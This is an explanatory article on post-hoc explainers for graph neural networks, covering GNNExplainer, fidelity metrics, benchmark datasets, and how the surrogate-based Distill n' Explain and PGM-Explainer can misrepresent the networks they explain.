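# How explainers for graph neural networks can misrepresent the model they explain

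## What post-hoc explainers for graph neural networks do

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them, usually with a few numbers that describe each node. The nodes and edges might be the atoms and bonds of a molecule, or the accounts and transfers in a payment network. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes GNNs as the default class of model for data with relational structure, with uses from drug discovery to fraud detection.

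The predictions of a graph neural network (GNN) are hard to explain because the computation mixes information from many nodes through several nonlinear steps. A post-hoc explainer is a method for finding which parts of the input a prediction depended on, applied after the GNN is trained and without changing it. Many explainers do this by fitting a separate model, so the explanation may describe that model, or regularities in the data, instead of the GNN.

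### Message passing

A GNN computes by message passing. Every node starts with a vector of features. In each layer a node collects a message from each neighbour, combines the messages in a way that ignores their order (a sum or a mean, for example) and uses the result to update its own vector. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write one layer as three functions, where h is a node's vector:

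message from u to v = MSG(h(u), h(v))

combined message at v = AGG(all messages from v's neighbours)

new h(v) = UPDATE(combined message, old h(v))

After k layers, a node's vector can depend on anything within k steps of it and on nothing further away.

A five-node graph shaped like a house, a square with a triangle on top, shows the mechanism. It has six edges and five nodes: one roof node, two shoulders and two bottom corners. Every node starts with the number 1. In each layer, a node receives its neighbours' current numbers as messages and replaces its own number with their sum. After one layer, every node holds its degree (its number of neighbours), which is 2 for the roof and each bottom corner and 3 for each shoulder. After two layers, the roof holds 6, each shoulder 7 and each bottom corner 5.

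Node classification assigns each node a class based on its final vector. In the house, the roof and the bottom corners all hold a 2 after one layer, so one layer cannot distinguish them. After two layers, all three positions have different values. Graph classification assigns one class to the whole graph, so the GNN needs a further step, a readout, that pools the node vectors. If the readout is a sum, one layer is enough to distinguish the house from a five-node ring, because the house gives 12 and the ring gives 10. Real GNNs use long vectors and learned weights at every step, so nobody can work out the reason for a prediction from the numbers as we can here.

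### The search for an explanation subgraph

Most post-hoc explainers for graphs start from the target GNN, the trained network that made the prediction, and search for an explanation subgraph, a small set of nodes and edges presented as the reason for that prediction. Ying and colleagues designed GNNExplainer, the simplest case to study, to find the subgraph that shares the most information with the prediction. Since the target GNN is fixed, this means finding a small subgraph on which the GNN's prediction is as certain as possible.

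Nobody can try every subgraph. A neighbourhood with 100 edges has about 10³⁰ possible sets of edges. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight m between 0 and 1, a soft mask, multiplies the edges by their weights and feeds the result to the target GNN. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

loss = −log p(ŷ | masked graph) + α · Σ m + β · Σ H(m)

with H(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)

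ŷ is the class the target GNN predicted on the full graph, and both sums run over the edges. The first term is the cross-entropy to the original prediction. It is 0.11 if the GNN still gives ŷ a probability of 0.9 on the masked graph, and 0.69 if the probability falls to 0.5. The α term penalizes the mask's size, so edges that the prediction does not need lose weight. The β term penalizes entropy, which pushes weights towards 0 or 1. An edge with weight 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, while one with weight 0.95 has an entropy of only 0.20. Finally, the explainer drops the edges with low weights, which turns the soft mask into a hard one, and shows what remains. It can also learn a similar mask over node features.

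GNNExplainer uses gradient descent to adjust the mask weights directly, without training a separate network. It runs a new optimisation from scratch for each prediction and leaves the target GNN's parameters unchanged. It passes every candidate mask through the target GNN.

Ying and colleagues justify fractional edge weights with a convexity assumption. They acknowledge that the assumption does not hold for neural networks, but report that the method still finds good masks in practice. A graph with fractional edges is also unlike anything in the GNN's training data. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) warns that weights between 0 and 1 can introduce new meaning or noise into the graph.

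After the final cut-off, an explanation subgraph may no longer lead the GNN to its original prediction. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) fed explanation subgraphs back into the GNN on a benchmark with house-shaped subgraphs planted in a larger graph. With GNNExplainer, 19% of the predicted labels changed, and the figure rose to 66% for roof nodes with a limit of six edges.

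### Where a second model comes in

An auxiliary model is any separately fitted model that stands between the target GNN and the explanation. Such models play three different roles.

A surrogate imitates the target GNN's outputs, either for all inputs (a global surrogate) or near one input (a local one), and the explainer then explains the surrogate. In the usual local procedure, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the explainer collects inputs close to the one in question, records the target GNN's prediction for each, fits a simple model such as a decision tree to these records, and derives the explanation from that model. This assumes that the GNN behaves simply in the region around the input. The explainer RelEx unusually uses a second GNN as the surrogate. It trains this GNN on the target's predictions for connected subgraphs sampled around a node, then searches for a mask on it. Yuan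 and colleagues point out that this surrogate is no easier to interpret than the original, and that the mask search could have run on the original directly.

A learned selector is a network that outputs which edges or nodes belong in the explanation. It is trained once, over many graphs, usually with a loss like GNNExplainer's, and can then produce a mask for a new graph without a new optimisation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) names speed as the advantage, but says the approach assumes that the selector will work safely on graphs it was not trained on. In GraphMask, for example, the selector predicts separately for each layer of the target GNN whether an edge can be dropped without changing the prediction, and replaces each dropped message with a learned vector.

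The remaining role is the stand-in, a model that replaces the target GNN or its input before the explaining starts. A developer may retrain the GNN, for instance to make it behave better on small fragments, and then explain the retrained version. Or the developer may train a generator and use its graphs to represent a whole class. XGNN, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that adds edges one at a time, building graphs to which the target GNN gives a high score for a chosen class. Yuan and colleagues caution that the patterns it finds may not exist in the real world.

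Dai and Wang (2021) argued in *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* that post-hoc explanations can be biased and misrepresent a GNN's true reasons because they do not come directly from the GNN. To reduce this risk, they proposed a self-explainable GNN, which outputs an explanation along with its prediction and so needs no additional explainer, though Azzolin (2026) notes that such explanations have weaknesses of their own. The 2022 survey, which Dai and Wang wrote with six colleagues, attributes the problem more narrowly to the explainer model, saying that post-hoc methods may misinterpret the inner workings of the target model because they use one.

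These two versions cover different methods. The 2021 wording applies to GNNExplainer because it is post-hoc, but GNNExplainer has no second network that could misrepresent the target GNN. Its errors come from the fractional weights and the cut-off. The survey still cites it as its example of an additional explainer model, which obscures a useful distinction between post-hoc methods that have a second network and those that don't. "Auxiliary-model bias" is a convenient label for the narrower problem, a systematic difference between an explanation and the target GNN's behaviour that comes from the auxiliary model.

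Yuan and colleagues wrote that explainers with a learning step tend to capture the link between inputs and predictions better, but deserve less trust when that step adds another black box. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, warned that post-hoc methods can pick out features that have only a spurious correlation with the task. These concerns are based on how the methods work. They make the problem plausible, but its size for any particular explainer has to be measured.

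### Faithfulness, plausibility and the two fidelities

Researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the target GNN actually uses. Plausibility is how far it matches what people expect, or what a dataset's designers planted in the data. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, counts an explanation as faithful if it can reproduce the model's behaviour on its own, and treats plausibility as closeness to human rationales. Yuan and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that an explanation should identify the features that affect the model's predictions, whether or not humans consider them important.

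The usual scores for faithfulness are Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. Let G be the input graph, S the explanation subgraph and G∖S what is left of the graph without it. Let p be the probability that the target GNN gives to the class it originally predicted. Yuan and colleagues' definitions then come to this:

Fidelity+ = average over inputs of [ p(G) − p(G∖S) ]

Fidelity− = average over inputs of [ p(G) − p(S) ]

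Fidelity+ is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the explanation subgraph is removed, and a high value is good. Fidelity− is the drop when only the explanation subgraph is kept, and a low value is good. Suppose the GNN gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 on the full graph, 0.30 without the explanation subgraph and 0.90 on that subgraph alone. Fidelity+ is then 0.65 and Fidelity− is 0.05, which are roughly the values one hopes for.

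An explanation can do well on one score and poorly on the other, because Fidelity+ tests whether the subgraph is necessary for the prediction and Fidelity− tests whether it is sufficient. Yuan and colleagues' own comparison included PGExplainer, a learned selector, which they tested on small graphs that each contain one of two planted shapes. When its explanations left out 70% of the input, Fidelity− was 0.02, so the selected part nearly always preserved the prediction, but Fidelity+ was only 0.11, so the GNN did almost as well without that part. Such a gap can arise because several parts of the graph each support the same prediction, or because the explainer selected the wrong part.

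Metric names vary between papers, so a reader comparing papers has to check the definitions each time. In the survey by Dai and colleagues, Fidelity+ starts from an empty input and adds the most important features first, and a fast rise is good. Fidelity− removes edges in order of importance, and a fast fall is good. The survey's Fidelity− is therefore closest to what Yuan and colleagues call Fidelity+. *BAGEL* calls much the same pair of ideas comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

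There is also a version of both scores that replaces probabilities with right or wrong answers, and there the question is what counts as right. Yuan and colleagues' text defines the reference as the GNN's original prediction, in which case the score just counts changed predictions. They also describe the score as a difference in accuracy, which suggests the true label. For a misclassified input the two readings give different results. *GraphFramEx* (2022), an evaluation framework, makes the choice explicit by separating explanations of the phenomenon, which concern the true label, from explanations of the model. Only the latter bear on faithfulness. (Both fidelities have a further defect, which *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) traces to the shift in distribution when an explainer cuts pieces out of a graph.)

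### The datasets

Experiments in this field reuse a small number of datasets. To make the synthetic ones, designers attach copies of a small pattern, called a motif, to a larger base graph and let the motif determine the labels. Researchers then treat this ground-truth motif as the correct explanation. The "BA" in some dataset names stands for the Barabási–Albert model, which grows a random graph by adding nodes that are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links.

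| Dataset | Task | Contents | Reference explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House (also BA-Shapes) | Node classification, 4 classes | A BA graph of 300 nodes with 80 houses attached, plus random extra edges | The house |
| BA-Community | Node classification, 8 classes | Two BA-House graphs joined together, with random node features | The house |
| Tree-Cycles | Node classification, 2 classes | A binary tree of 8 levels with 80 six-node rings attached | The ring |
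| BA-2motifs | Graph classification, 2 classes | Small BA graphs, each with a house or a five-node ring | The house or the ring |
| MUTAG | Graph classification, 2 classes | Molecules that do or do not cause mutations in a bacterium | Certain chemical groups |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | Node classification, 2 classes | 3,783 accounts of Bitcoin traders who rate one another's trustworthiness | No planted motif |

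In BA-House, the four node classes are the roof, the shoulders, the bottom corners and everything outside a house. BA-Community has eight classes because a node's class also depends on which of the graph's two halves it is in. All nodes in BA-House, Tree-Cycles and BA-2motifs have the same features, so predictions can depend only on the graph's structure.

Descriptions of the benchmark datasets vary between papers. Yuan and colleagues give BA-2motifs 800 graphs, while the survey by Dai and colleagues gives 800 in its text and 1,000 in its table. The discrepancy is larger for MUTAG because the name covers two collections. Ying and colleagues used 4,337 molecules, while the survey lists 188. The reference explanation for MUTAG also differs. Dai and colleagues name the groups NH₂ and NO₂, whereas Yuan and colleagues name carbon rings and NO₂, so an explainer that highlights a carbon ring is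 correct only under the second definition.

Scoring an explanation against a ground-truth motif measures its plausibility, although papers usually call this score accuracy. Ying and colleagues used this score when they reported that GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average, and they set the permitted size of the explanation to the size of the planted motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues object that a user with a real graph would not know that size.

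They also found that the common scoring method, the area under the ROC curve, overstates how well explainers perform. It measures the chance that a random edge from the motif ranks above a random edge from outside it. Since most edges lie outside the motif and are easy to rank low, the score is high. For shoulder nodes in BA-House, GNNExplainer scored 0.98 on this measure but 0.51 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which ignores the many easy cases.

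### A perfect score for the wrong reason

An invented case shows how far plausibility and faithfulness can separate. Take a simplified BA-House with two classes, inside a house and outside. Suppose that every node in the base graph has at least five neighbours and every node in a house has between two and four. A GNN with one layer of message passing can then solve the task by counting. All nodes start with the number 1, so the sum of a node's messages is its degree d, and the GNN can turn this into a probability for the class "house":

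p = 1 / (1 + e^(2d − 9))

p is at least 0.73 for nodes with four neighbours or fewer, and at most 0.27 for nodes with five or more. The GNN labels every node correctly, although nothing in its computation represents a house.

An explainer accounts for the prediction on a roof node, which has two neighbours, by highlighting the six edges of the house. These edges match the ground-truth motif exactly, but the GNN's behaviour appears to differ from what this explanation suggests.

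| Input to the GNN | Degree of the roof node | Probability of "house" |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 2 | 0.993 |
| Full graph without the six house edges | 0 | 0.9999 |
| The house alone | 2 | 0.993 |
| Full graph with three more edges from the roof to the base graph | 5 | 0.269 |

Fidelity+ is 0.993 − 0.9999, or −0.007, because the GNN becomes slightly more certain when the supposed reason is removed. Fidelity− is exactly 0, the value of an ideal explanation, although any other subgraph that left the roof with two neighbours would score the same. A low Fidelity+ alone might mean that the GNN had a second way to reach its prediction. The last row rules that out, because the GNN no longer predicts "house" even though all six edges of the house are present, so the explanation is unfaithful despite being fully plausible.

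An auxiliary model could produce this mistake. On this dataset, "belongs to a house" and "has fewer than five neighbours" pick out the same nodes. A surrogate that had learned to recognise houses would therefore agree with the target GNN on every label, and its distillation error, the difference between its outputs and the target's, would be zero when measured on labels. Its explanation would still describe the surrogate rather than the target, because agreement on outputs over a dataset does not show which inputs a model uses. Scoring the explanation against the planted motif would not catch the mistake, since the explanation would score well for highlighting the house.

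Trained GNNs show a milder form of the same mismatch. Himmelhuber and colleagues trained a three-layer GNN on BA-House and gave it different pieces of the graph around a left shoulder node. The GNN predicted the correct label in nearly all cases from the whole house, the triangle alone or the square alone, with about the same certainty. Averaged over all shoulder nodes, it was slightly less certain on the house (an entropy of 0.96) than on its entire field of view (0.93). The house is therefore at best a larger explanation than this GNN needs, yet an explainer that returned only the triangle would score lower for leaving out the rest. They propose testing candidate motifs on each trained GNN instead of taking the reference explanation from the way the dataset was built.

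## Distill n' Explain, which explains a simplified copy of the network

Distill n' Explain (DnX) is a post-hoc explainer that uses a global surrogate. It trains a linear GNN to imitate the target GNN on every node of a graph, then derives all its explanations from this copy. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that if the copy approximates the target well, whatever strongly influences one model's output should also matter to the other's. The invented house example shows how this can fail, since two models can agree on every label while using different properties of the graph. For DnX there is a theorem about the gap, measurements of how well the copy matches the target, and a control experiment that does not involve the target GNN.

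### Training the copy

The copy is a simple graph convolution (SGC), a GNN with no nonlinear steps between its layers. Without those steps, all the layers collapse into one matrix product:

copy's output = softmax(P^L X Θ)

with P = (D + I)^(−1/2) (A + I) (D + I)^(−1/2)

X holds the node features and Θ the learned weights. The softmax function turns the result into class probabilities. A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, D holds the nodes' degrees, and I adds an edge from each node to itself. For two neighbours with degrees d and d′, the entry in P is 1/√((d + 1)(d′ + 1)), so an edge to a node with many neighbours counts for less. Raising P to the power L sums over all walks of L steps between two nodes. In the experiments L is 3, the number of layers in the target GNNs.

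Training a simple model on the outputs of a more complex one is known as distillation. Pereira and colleagues minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

The sum runs over all nodes and classes. Here p is the target GNN's probability for a class, and q is the copy's. The divergence is zero only if p and q match exactly. If the target gives a node the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the copy gives it (0.7, 0.3), that node adds 0.12 to the sum. This procedure needs only the target's outputs, whereas GNNExplainer needs the target's gradients.

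The copy has far fewer parameters than the main target in the experiments, a graph convolutional network (GCN) with 20 units in each of its three layers and a small classifier on top. According to the paper's appendix, each node's features are its degree in one-hot form, a vector with a single 1 in the position for that degree. Θ then contains one set of class weights per degree, so the copy gives all nodes with three neighbours the same class weights, wherever they are in the graph.

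### From the copy to node scores

Since the copy is linear, its prediction for a node i is a sum of separate contributions from the nodes around it. Before the softmax, the class scores z are:

z = b + Σ c(j), with c(j) = w(i, j) · x(j)Θ

Here b is a constant, x(j) is the feature vector of node j, and the walk weight w(i, j) is the entry of P^L for nodes i and j. Each contribution c(j) is a vector with one number per class. Nodes more than L steps away from node i have a walk weight of zero.

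DnX looks for a mask e over the nodes that keeps the class scores close to their original values:

minimise ‖ Σ e(j) c(j) − Σ c(j) ‖², with every e(j) ≥ 0 and Σ e(j) = 1

DnX requires the weights to sum to 1 because otherwise the best mask would keep every node and explain nothing. The masked sum is therefore a weighted average of the contributions, and DnX finds the average closest to the total. This problem is convex, so gradient descent can reach the global optimum. GNNExplainer lacks this guarantee because its mask passes through a nonlinear network.

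FastDnX, the quicker variant, skips the optimisation. It scores each node by how far its contribution points in the same direction as the total:

score(j) = c(j) · (z − b)

For example, suppose three nodes contribute (3, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), which sum to (4, 3). FastDnX scores them 15, 4 and 6. The optimal DnX mask puts all its weight on the first node, because no weighted average of the three contributions is closer to (4, 3) than (3, 1) is. Both methods favour the same node, but FastDnX also ranks the other two.

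Writing out the FastDnX score shows where the target GNN comes in:

score(j) = w(i, j) × [ x(j)Θ · (z − b) ]

The walk weight depends only on the graph. Everything the copy took from the target is in the bracket, the learned factor.

### The distillation bound

Pereira and colleagues support their hypothesis with a theorem that bounds how unfaithful an explanation can be to the target. They use the definition of faithfulness from Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju's *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021). Under this definition, applying the explanation as a mask should barely change the model's output for the node, with or without a little noise added to the node features. Unfaithfulness is the average change in output over the original graph and its noisy versions.

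Let f be the target GNN, g the copy, G the graph and Gₑ the graph with the explanation applied as a mask. The proof inserts the copy's two outputs between the target's two outputs and uses the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

‖f(G) − f(Gₑ)‖ ≤ ‖f(G) − g(G)‖ + ‖g(G) − g(Gₑ)‖ + ‖g(Gₑ) − f(Gₑ)‖

≤ α + γ · ‖Δw‖ + α

The middle term measures how unfaithful the explanation is to the copy. Softmax never increases the distance between two inputs, so this term is at most γΔw, where Δw is the change in the node's walk weights and γ is a constant that depends on Θ, the features and the noise. The distance between the target's and the copy's outputs is at most the distillation error α, which appears twice because the two models are compared on both the full graph and the masked one.

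The outputs from before, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), are √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, apart, so the 2α term adds 0.57 to the bound. Two probability vectors can be at most √2, or 1.41, apart, so this copy error alone adds 40% of the maximum distance, even though both models predict the same class. Once α reaches 0.71, the 2α term equals that maximum and the theorem guarantees nothing. With two classes, an α of 0.71 means a difference of 0.5 in the probability of either class.

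α also has to cover more than the theorem's wording suggests. In the appendix, the proof applies it to the original graph, to every noisy version, and to the masked version of each. Pereira and colleagues train the copy only on the target's predictions for the intact graph, so nothing in the training makes the two models agree on masked graphs, which are out-of-distribution inputs for both. Suppose the copy is off by 0.05 on the intact graph and by 0.60 on the masked one. The two errors together add 0.65 to the bound, while doubling the error on the intact graph would suggest 0.10.

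### Distillation accuracy and the BA-Community paradox

Pereira and colleagues give no values for α. They report distillation accuracy, the share of nodes for which the copy and the target predict the same class. For the GCN, it ranges from 86.6% on BA-Community to 99.9% on BA-Grids, a dataset with nine-node grids attached to a Barabási–Albert graph. On the Bitcoin-Alpha trust network, it is 90.4%. Because the copy was trained on the target's predictions for all nodes, these figures measure how well it fits nodes it was trained on. They do not measure differences in probability that leave the predicted class unchanged, or agreement on masked graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) provides a closer check by comparing a later surrogate with its original on individual predictions and on the explanations each produces.

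The copy is worst on BA-Community, yet DnX's explanations for this dataset include 94.6% of the planted motif's nodes and FastDnX's include 95.4%, more than those of the three other explainers in the paper. This suggests that the quality of the explanations does not depend on the quality of the copy.

The confusion matrix, which compares the copy's predictions with the target's for each class, resolves the paradox. The copy identifies almost all base nodes correctly but confuses many motif nodes with one another. It only has to tell motif nodes from base nodes to score well, because the roof and shoulder nodes of a house share the same reference explanation, the house itself.

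Pereira and colleagues regard this as support for their hypothesis, but it also shows how easy it is to score well. They evaluate explanations only for motif nodes, where the copy makes most of its mistakes. The copy and the target GNN predict different classes for 13.4% of the 1,400 nodes, or about 188. If nearly all of these are among the 800 motif nodes, the two models disagree on almost a quarter of the nodes whose predictions the copy is supposed to explain. For those nodes, the explanation is of a prediction that the target GNN did not make, but it can still get a perfect score.

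Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar problem outside graphs. Some surrogates fitted to regression networks matched their network closely but missed its gains over simpler models. Several of these surrogates predicted the data worse than a linear model trained on it directly. A surrogate can therefore agree closely with a network on average and still miss the behaviour that made the network worth explaining.

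### A ranking that ignores the target GNN

Because such a simple copy did so well, Pereira and colleagues asked whether the benchmarks were too easy. They tested a control that ranks the nodes around i by the walk weight w(i, j) alone, again with L = 3. This control uses the graph but no trained model, and it would have ranked first among all the GCN explainers in their comparison on all six synthetic datasets.

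| Dataset | Distillation accuracy | DnX | FastDnX | Walk weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 94.2% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| BA-Community | 86.6% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| BA-Grids | 99.9% | 89.8% | 93.9% | 99.9% |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7% | 83.3% | 87.3% | 95.9% |
| Tree-Grids | 98.0% | 80.2% | 85.0% | 90.4% |
| BA-Bottle | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

(Tree-Grids attaches grids to a binary tree, and BA-Bottle attaches five-node bottle shapes to a Barabási–Albert graph. The last three columns are accuracies against the planted motif.)

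The control works because motif nodes and base nodes differ in degree. In the datasets with a Barabási–Albert base, motif nodes have few neighbours and base nodes have many, with almost no overlap. A step from a shoulder (degree 3) to the roof (degree 2) has a weight of 1/√(4 × 3), or 0.29. A step from a bottom corner with one extra edge (degree 3) to a base node with 20 neighbours has a weight of 1/√(4 × 21), or 0.11. Walks that leave the house therefore lose weight quickly, and the nodes of the house rank highest. The degrees overlap considerably in the two tree datasets, where the control has its lowest scores, though they are still the best in the comparison.

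The control is also the FastDnX formula without the learned factor, which is the only part that carries information about the target GNN. Adding that factor lowered the score on every dataset. The factor could still be right, because the target may rely on something other than the whole motif, and a faithful explanation should then score lower. But a method with no access to the target scores higher than DnX on these datasets, so a high score on them cannot be evidence that DnX captures anything about the target.

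The theorem does not show that DnX is more faithful than the control either. Its middle term depends on the explanation only through Δw, the change in the walk weights. If an explanation keeps k nodes and sets the contributions of the rest to zero, Δw is smallest when those k nodes have the largest walk weights. The control picks exactly these nodes, so it has the best guarantee the theorem can offer for an explanation of that size. DnX may still be more faithful in practice, since the bound is only an upper limit, but showing this requires a test on the target itself.

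Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer had already criticised these benchmarks in 2021 and proposed alternatives. Pereira and colleagues tried two of these alternatives with a two-layer GCN. FastDnX scored 94.0% and 99.5%, and the control, now with L = 2, scored 93.0% and 99.6%, so the two methods were no easier to tell apart on the newer datasets.

### Where accuracy and fidelity disagree

Unlike the score against the planted motif, Fidelity− involves the target GNN. Pereira and colleagues calculate it from accuracy rather than probabilities and treat values closer to zero as better. On the two tree datasets, it ranks the explainers very differently than the planted-motif score does. Two of the explainers compared, PGExplainer (a learned selector) and PGM-Explainer (a local surrogate), have auxiliary models of their own.

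| Explainer | Tree-Cycles: accuracy | Tree-Cycles: Fidelity− | Tree-Grids: accuracy | Tree-Grids: Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 77.2% | −0.810 | 71.1% | −0.120 |
| PGExplainer | 92.4% | −0.830 | 76.7% | −0.175 |
| PGM-Explainer | 94.1% | −0.677 | 86.8% | −0.005 |
| DnX | 83.3% | −0.230 | 80.2% | −0.001 |
| FastDnX | 87.3% | −0.240 | 85.0% | 0.000 |

PGM-Explainer recovers more of the planted rings and grids than either version of DnX, but on Tree-Cycles its explanations preserve the target network's performance much less well.

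The minus signs are puzzling. According to the paper, a negative value means the target predicts better from the explanation alone. But accuracy could improve by 0.83 only if the target was initially right on at most 17% of the nodes, and the GCN's reported accuracy on Tree-Cycles is 97.8%. The numbers make more sense with the sign reversed, as losses in accuracy. The ranking is the same either way, because it depends only on distance from zero.

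An explanation can miss part of the motif and still preserve the prediction, as the triangle and the square did in the test by Himmelhuber and colleagues. The fidelity results are therefore better evidence for DnX, and they extend to real data. On Bitcoin-Alpha, with half of the input removed, Fidelity− was 0.012 for DnX and 0.004 for FastDnX, compared with 0.148 for GNNExplainer and 0.102 for the other two.

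This evidence is also limited because Fidelity− tests only whether the selected nodes are sufficient, and does so on fragments unlike the target's training data. On BA-House, all five explainers have the same value, 0.035. Pereira and colleagues give no fidelity for the control, which would be the most useful comparison. Without it, we cannot tell whether the copy's information about the target improved the explanations or whether nearby nodes with few neighbours would have preserved the predictions just as well.

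### The case for DnX and its stated limits

The main practical argument for Distill n' Explain is speed. Distillation took between 3 and 32 seconds per dataset for the GCN on a laptop, and the same copy can then be used to explain the prediction for any node. Even with a share of the distillation time included, FastDnX was at least 200 times faster than the other explainers on the Bitcoin networks, and over 40,000 times faster than PGM-Explainer. Once the copy exists, the computation needed for an explanation does not grow with the complexity of the original network. FastDnX also returns the same explanation every time for a given copy.

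DnX also agreed well with reference explanations that experts supplied for the Bitcoin networks, so this result does not depend on planted motifs. When candidate nodes could be up to three steps away, 95.8% of the top three nodes DnX chose on Bitcoin-Alpha were correct, compared with 81.5% for the best competitor. This still measures plausibility, and again there is no score for the control.

Part of Distill n' Explain's lead on the synthetic datasets depends on whether the methods are compared by node scores or edge scores. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges, so Pereira and colleagues averaged the scores of the edges at each node to get node scores. This gave PGExplainer an accuracy of only 70.6% on BA-Community. In the appendix, they converted node scores to edge scores and measured the area under the ROC curve. PGExplainer now reached 99.9%, ahead of FastDnX at 93.0%, and it came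 first on five of the six synthetic datasets for the GCN.

Pereira and colleagues do not expect DnX to work well on graph classification without changes, because simple linear GNNs cannot match recent GNNs on such tasks. They suggest using more powerful linear models as the copies, such as models that spread information through the graph in several ways or have connections that skip many layers.

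### Later tests

In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks Using Interpretable Local Surrogates*, Heidari, Taslakian and Rabusseau (2023) criticize DnX for using one copy for the whole graph. They argue that DnX has to fit every node even if a user wants only a few explanations, and that a single linear model is not expressive enough for graph-level tasks. Their method instead fits a sparse linear model around one input at a time. It scored higher than FastDnX on four of the six synthetic datasets, though by only 0.1 points on BA-Community.

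Their simplest baseline, which ranks nodes by the gradient of the target GNN's output and needs no auxiliary model, is a better test of whether the copy helps. It beat FastDnX on BA-Grids (97.9% against 93.9%), Tree-Cycles (92.2% against 87.3%) and Tree-Grids (89.8% against 85.0%), tied on BA-Bottle, and lost by 0.1 points on BA-House and 3.3 on BA-Community. The figures for DnX and FastDnX are identical to those in the 2023 DnX paper, so the methods may not have explained the same trained networks. For a user who has access to gradients, using a copy appears to bring no consistent gain on these datasets. The walk-weight control still scores higher than every method in the table on all six datasets.

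The form of DnX's output also limits its use. In *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025) studied how climate and land use affect the number of links between plants and pollinators. They needed the effect of each feature on a continuous quantity, but most explainers that treat the GNN as a black box suit classification and identify nodes. They therefore chose mostly gradient-based methods, though they list DnX among those available.

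An independent benchmark, *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025), covers the kind of case that Pereira and colleagues had warned about. It contains 50,000 molecules and seven yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. Its reference explanations have better support than most because the target evidently relied on the relevant atoms. When the researchers replaced those atoms with carbon, the target's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell from 99.8% to zero for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, a structure of two fused rings.

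They scored explainers separately on molecules with and without the pattern. If the pattern is present, the score is the area under the ROC curve for finding its atoms, where 0.5 is chance. If the pattern is absent, no atom should stand out, and the score is the share of molecules in which none does. On their most accurate standard GNN, a graph isomorphism network, DnX scored 0.60 with the pattern and 0.22 without it, while FastDnX scored 0.69 and 0.12. Both average 0.41, the lowest of the node explainers they tested on that network. On PAINS, a task based on 480 chemical patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening, DnX found the relevant atoms no better than chance (0.50), and FastDnX did worse (0.44).

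Proszewska and colleagues note that such explanations are faithful to the copy rather than to the GNN, and expected their quality to fall where the copy cannot mimic the GNN. They also expected poor results on molecules without the pattern, because a sum of contributions cannot express that something is absent. The results fit both expectations but do not show how much each matters. GNNExplainer located patterns about as well as FastDnX (0.67) and did far better when there was no pattern (0.68), so FastDnX's low average comes mostly from the molecules without one. Several gradient methods, which use no copy, also did poorly on those molecules, with scores as low as 0.39. Separating the two causes would require knowing how often the copy agreed with the GNN on each task, which the benchmark does not report.

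## PGM-Explainer and GraphLIME, which fit a simple model around one prediction

DnX fits one linear model to the target GNN's predictions for a whole graph. PGM-Explainer and GraphLIME are local surrogates, which fit a separate small model to each prediction. A simple model is more likely to match a complex one over a small region, but its form still limits what the explanation can express.

To collect its data, PGM-Explainer alters the input many times and records how the target GNN's predictions change. GraphLIME instead compares the GNN's existing predictions for neighbouring nodes, without altering the input.

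### How PGM-Explainer builds an explanation

Many explainers score each part of a graph separately and treat the scores as additive. Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, argue that this suits GNNs badly because GNNs combine their inputs nonlinearly. Their surrogate is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect random variables and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it.

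PGM-Explainer first generates data by running the target GNN on randomly altered copies of the graph. In each sample, every node has a fixed chance of having its features replaced by the average over all nodes, while the edges stay the same. For each node close enough to affect the prediction, PGM-Explainer records two bits: whether it altered the node's features, and whether the GNN's prediction for that node changed significantly. For graph classification, it records one bit per node and one for the graph's prediction. Vu and Thai used between 400 and 4,000 samples, depending on the dataset.

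Next, it tests pairs of variables for statistical dependence. It keeps the variables that depend on the target prediction, along with any that depend on those. Finally, it searches for the Bayesian network with the highest BIC (Bayesian information criterion):

BIC = log-likelihood of the samples − (log n / 2) × number of parameters

Here n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.45 to be worth including. An exhaustive search would take too long, so PGM-Explainer uses hill climbing, which improves the network in small steps and can stop before it finds the best one.

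The fitted network is the explanation. A user can read off the target variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest uninformative about the target. In a Bayesian network, it usually consists of the target's parents (the variables that point to it), its children (those it points to) and its children's other parents. In one of Vu and Thai's examples, the target is node C in a house with nodes A to E, and the fitted network has the arrows B→C, B→D, D→E, C→A and E→A. The blanket of C contains its parent B, its child A, and A's other parent, E. It leaves out D, although D is in both the house and the network.

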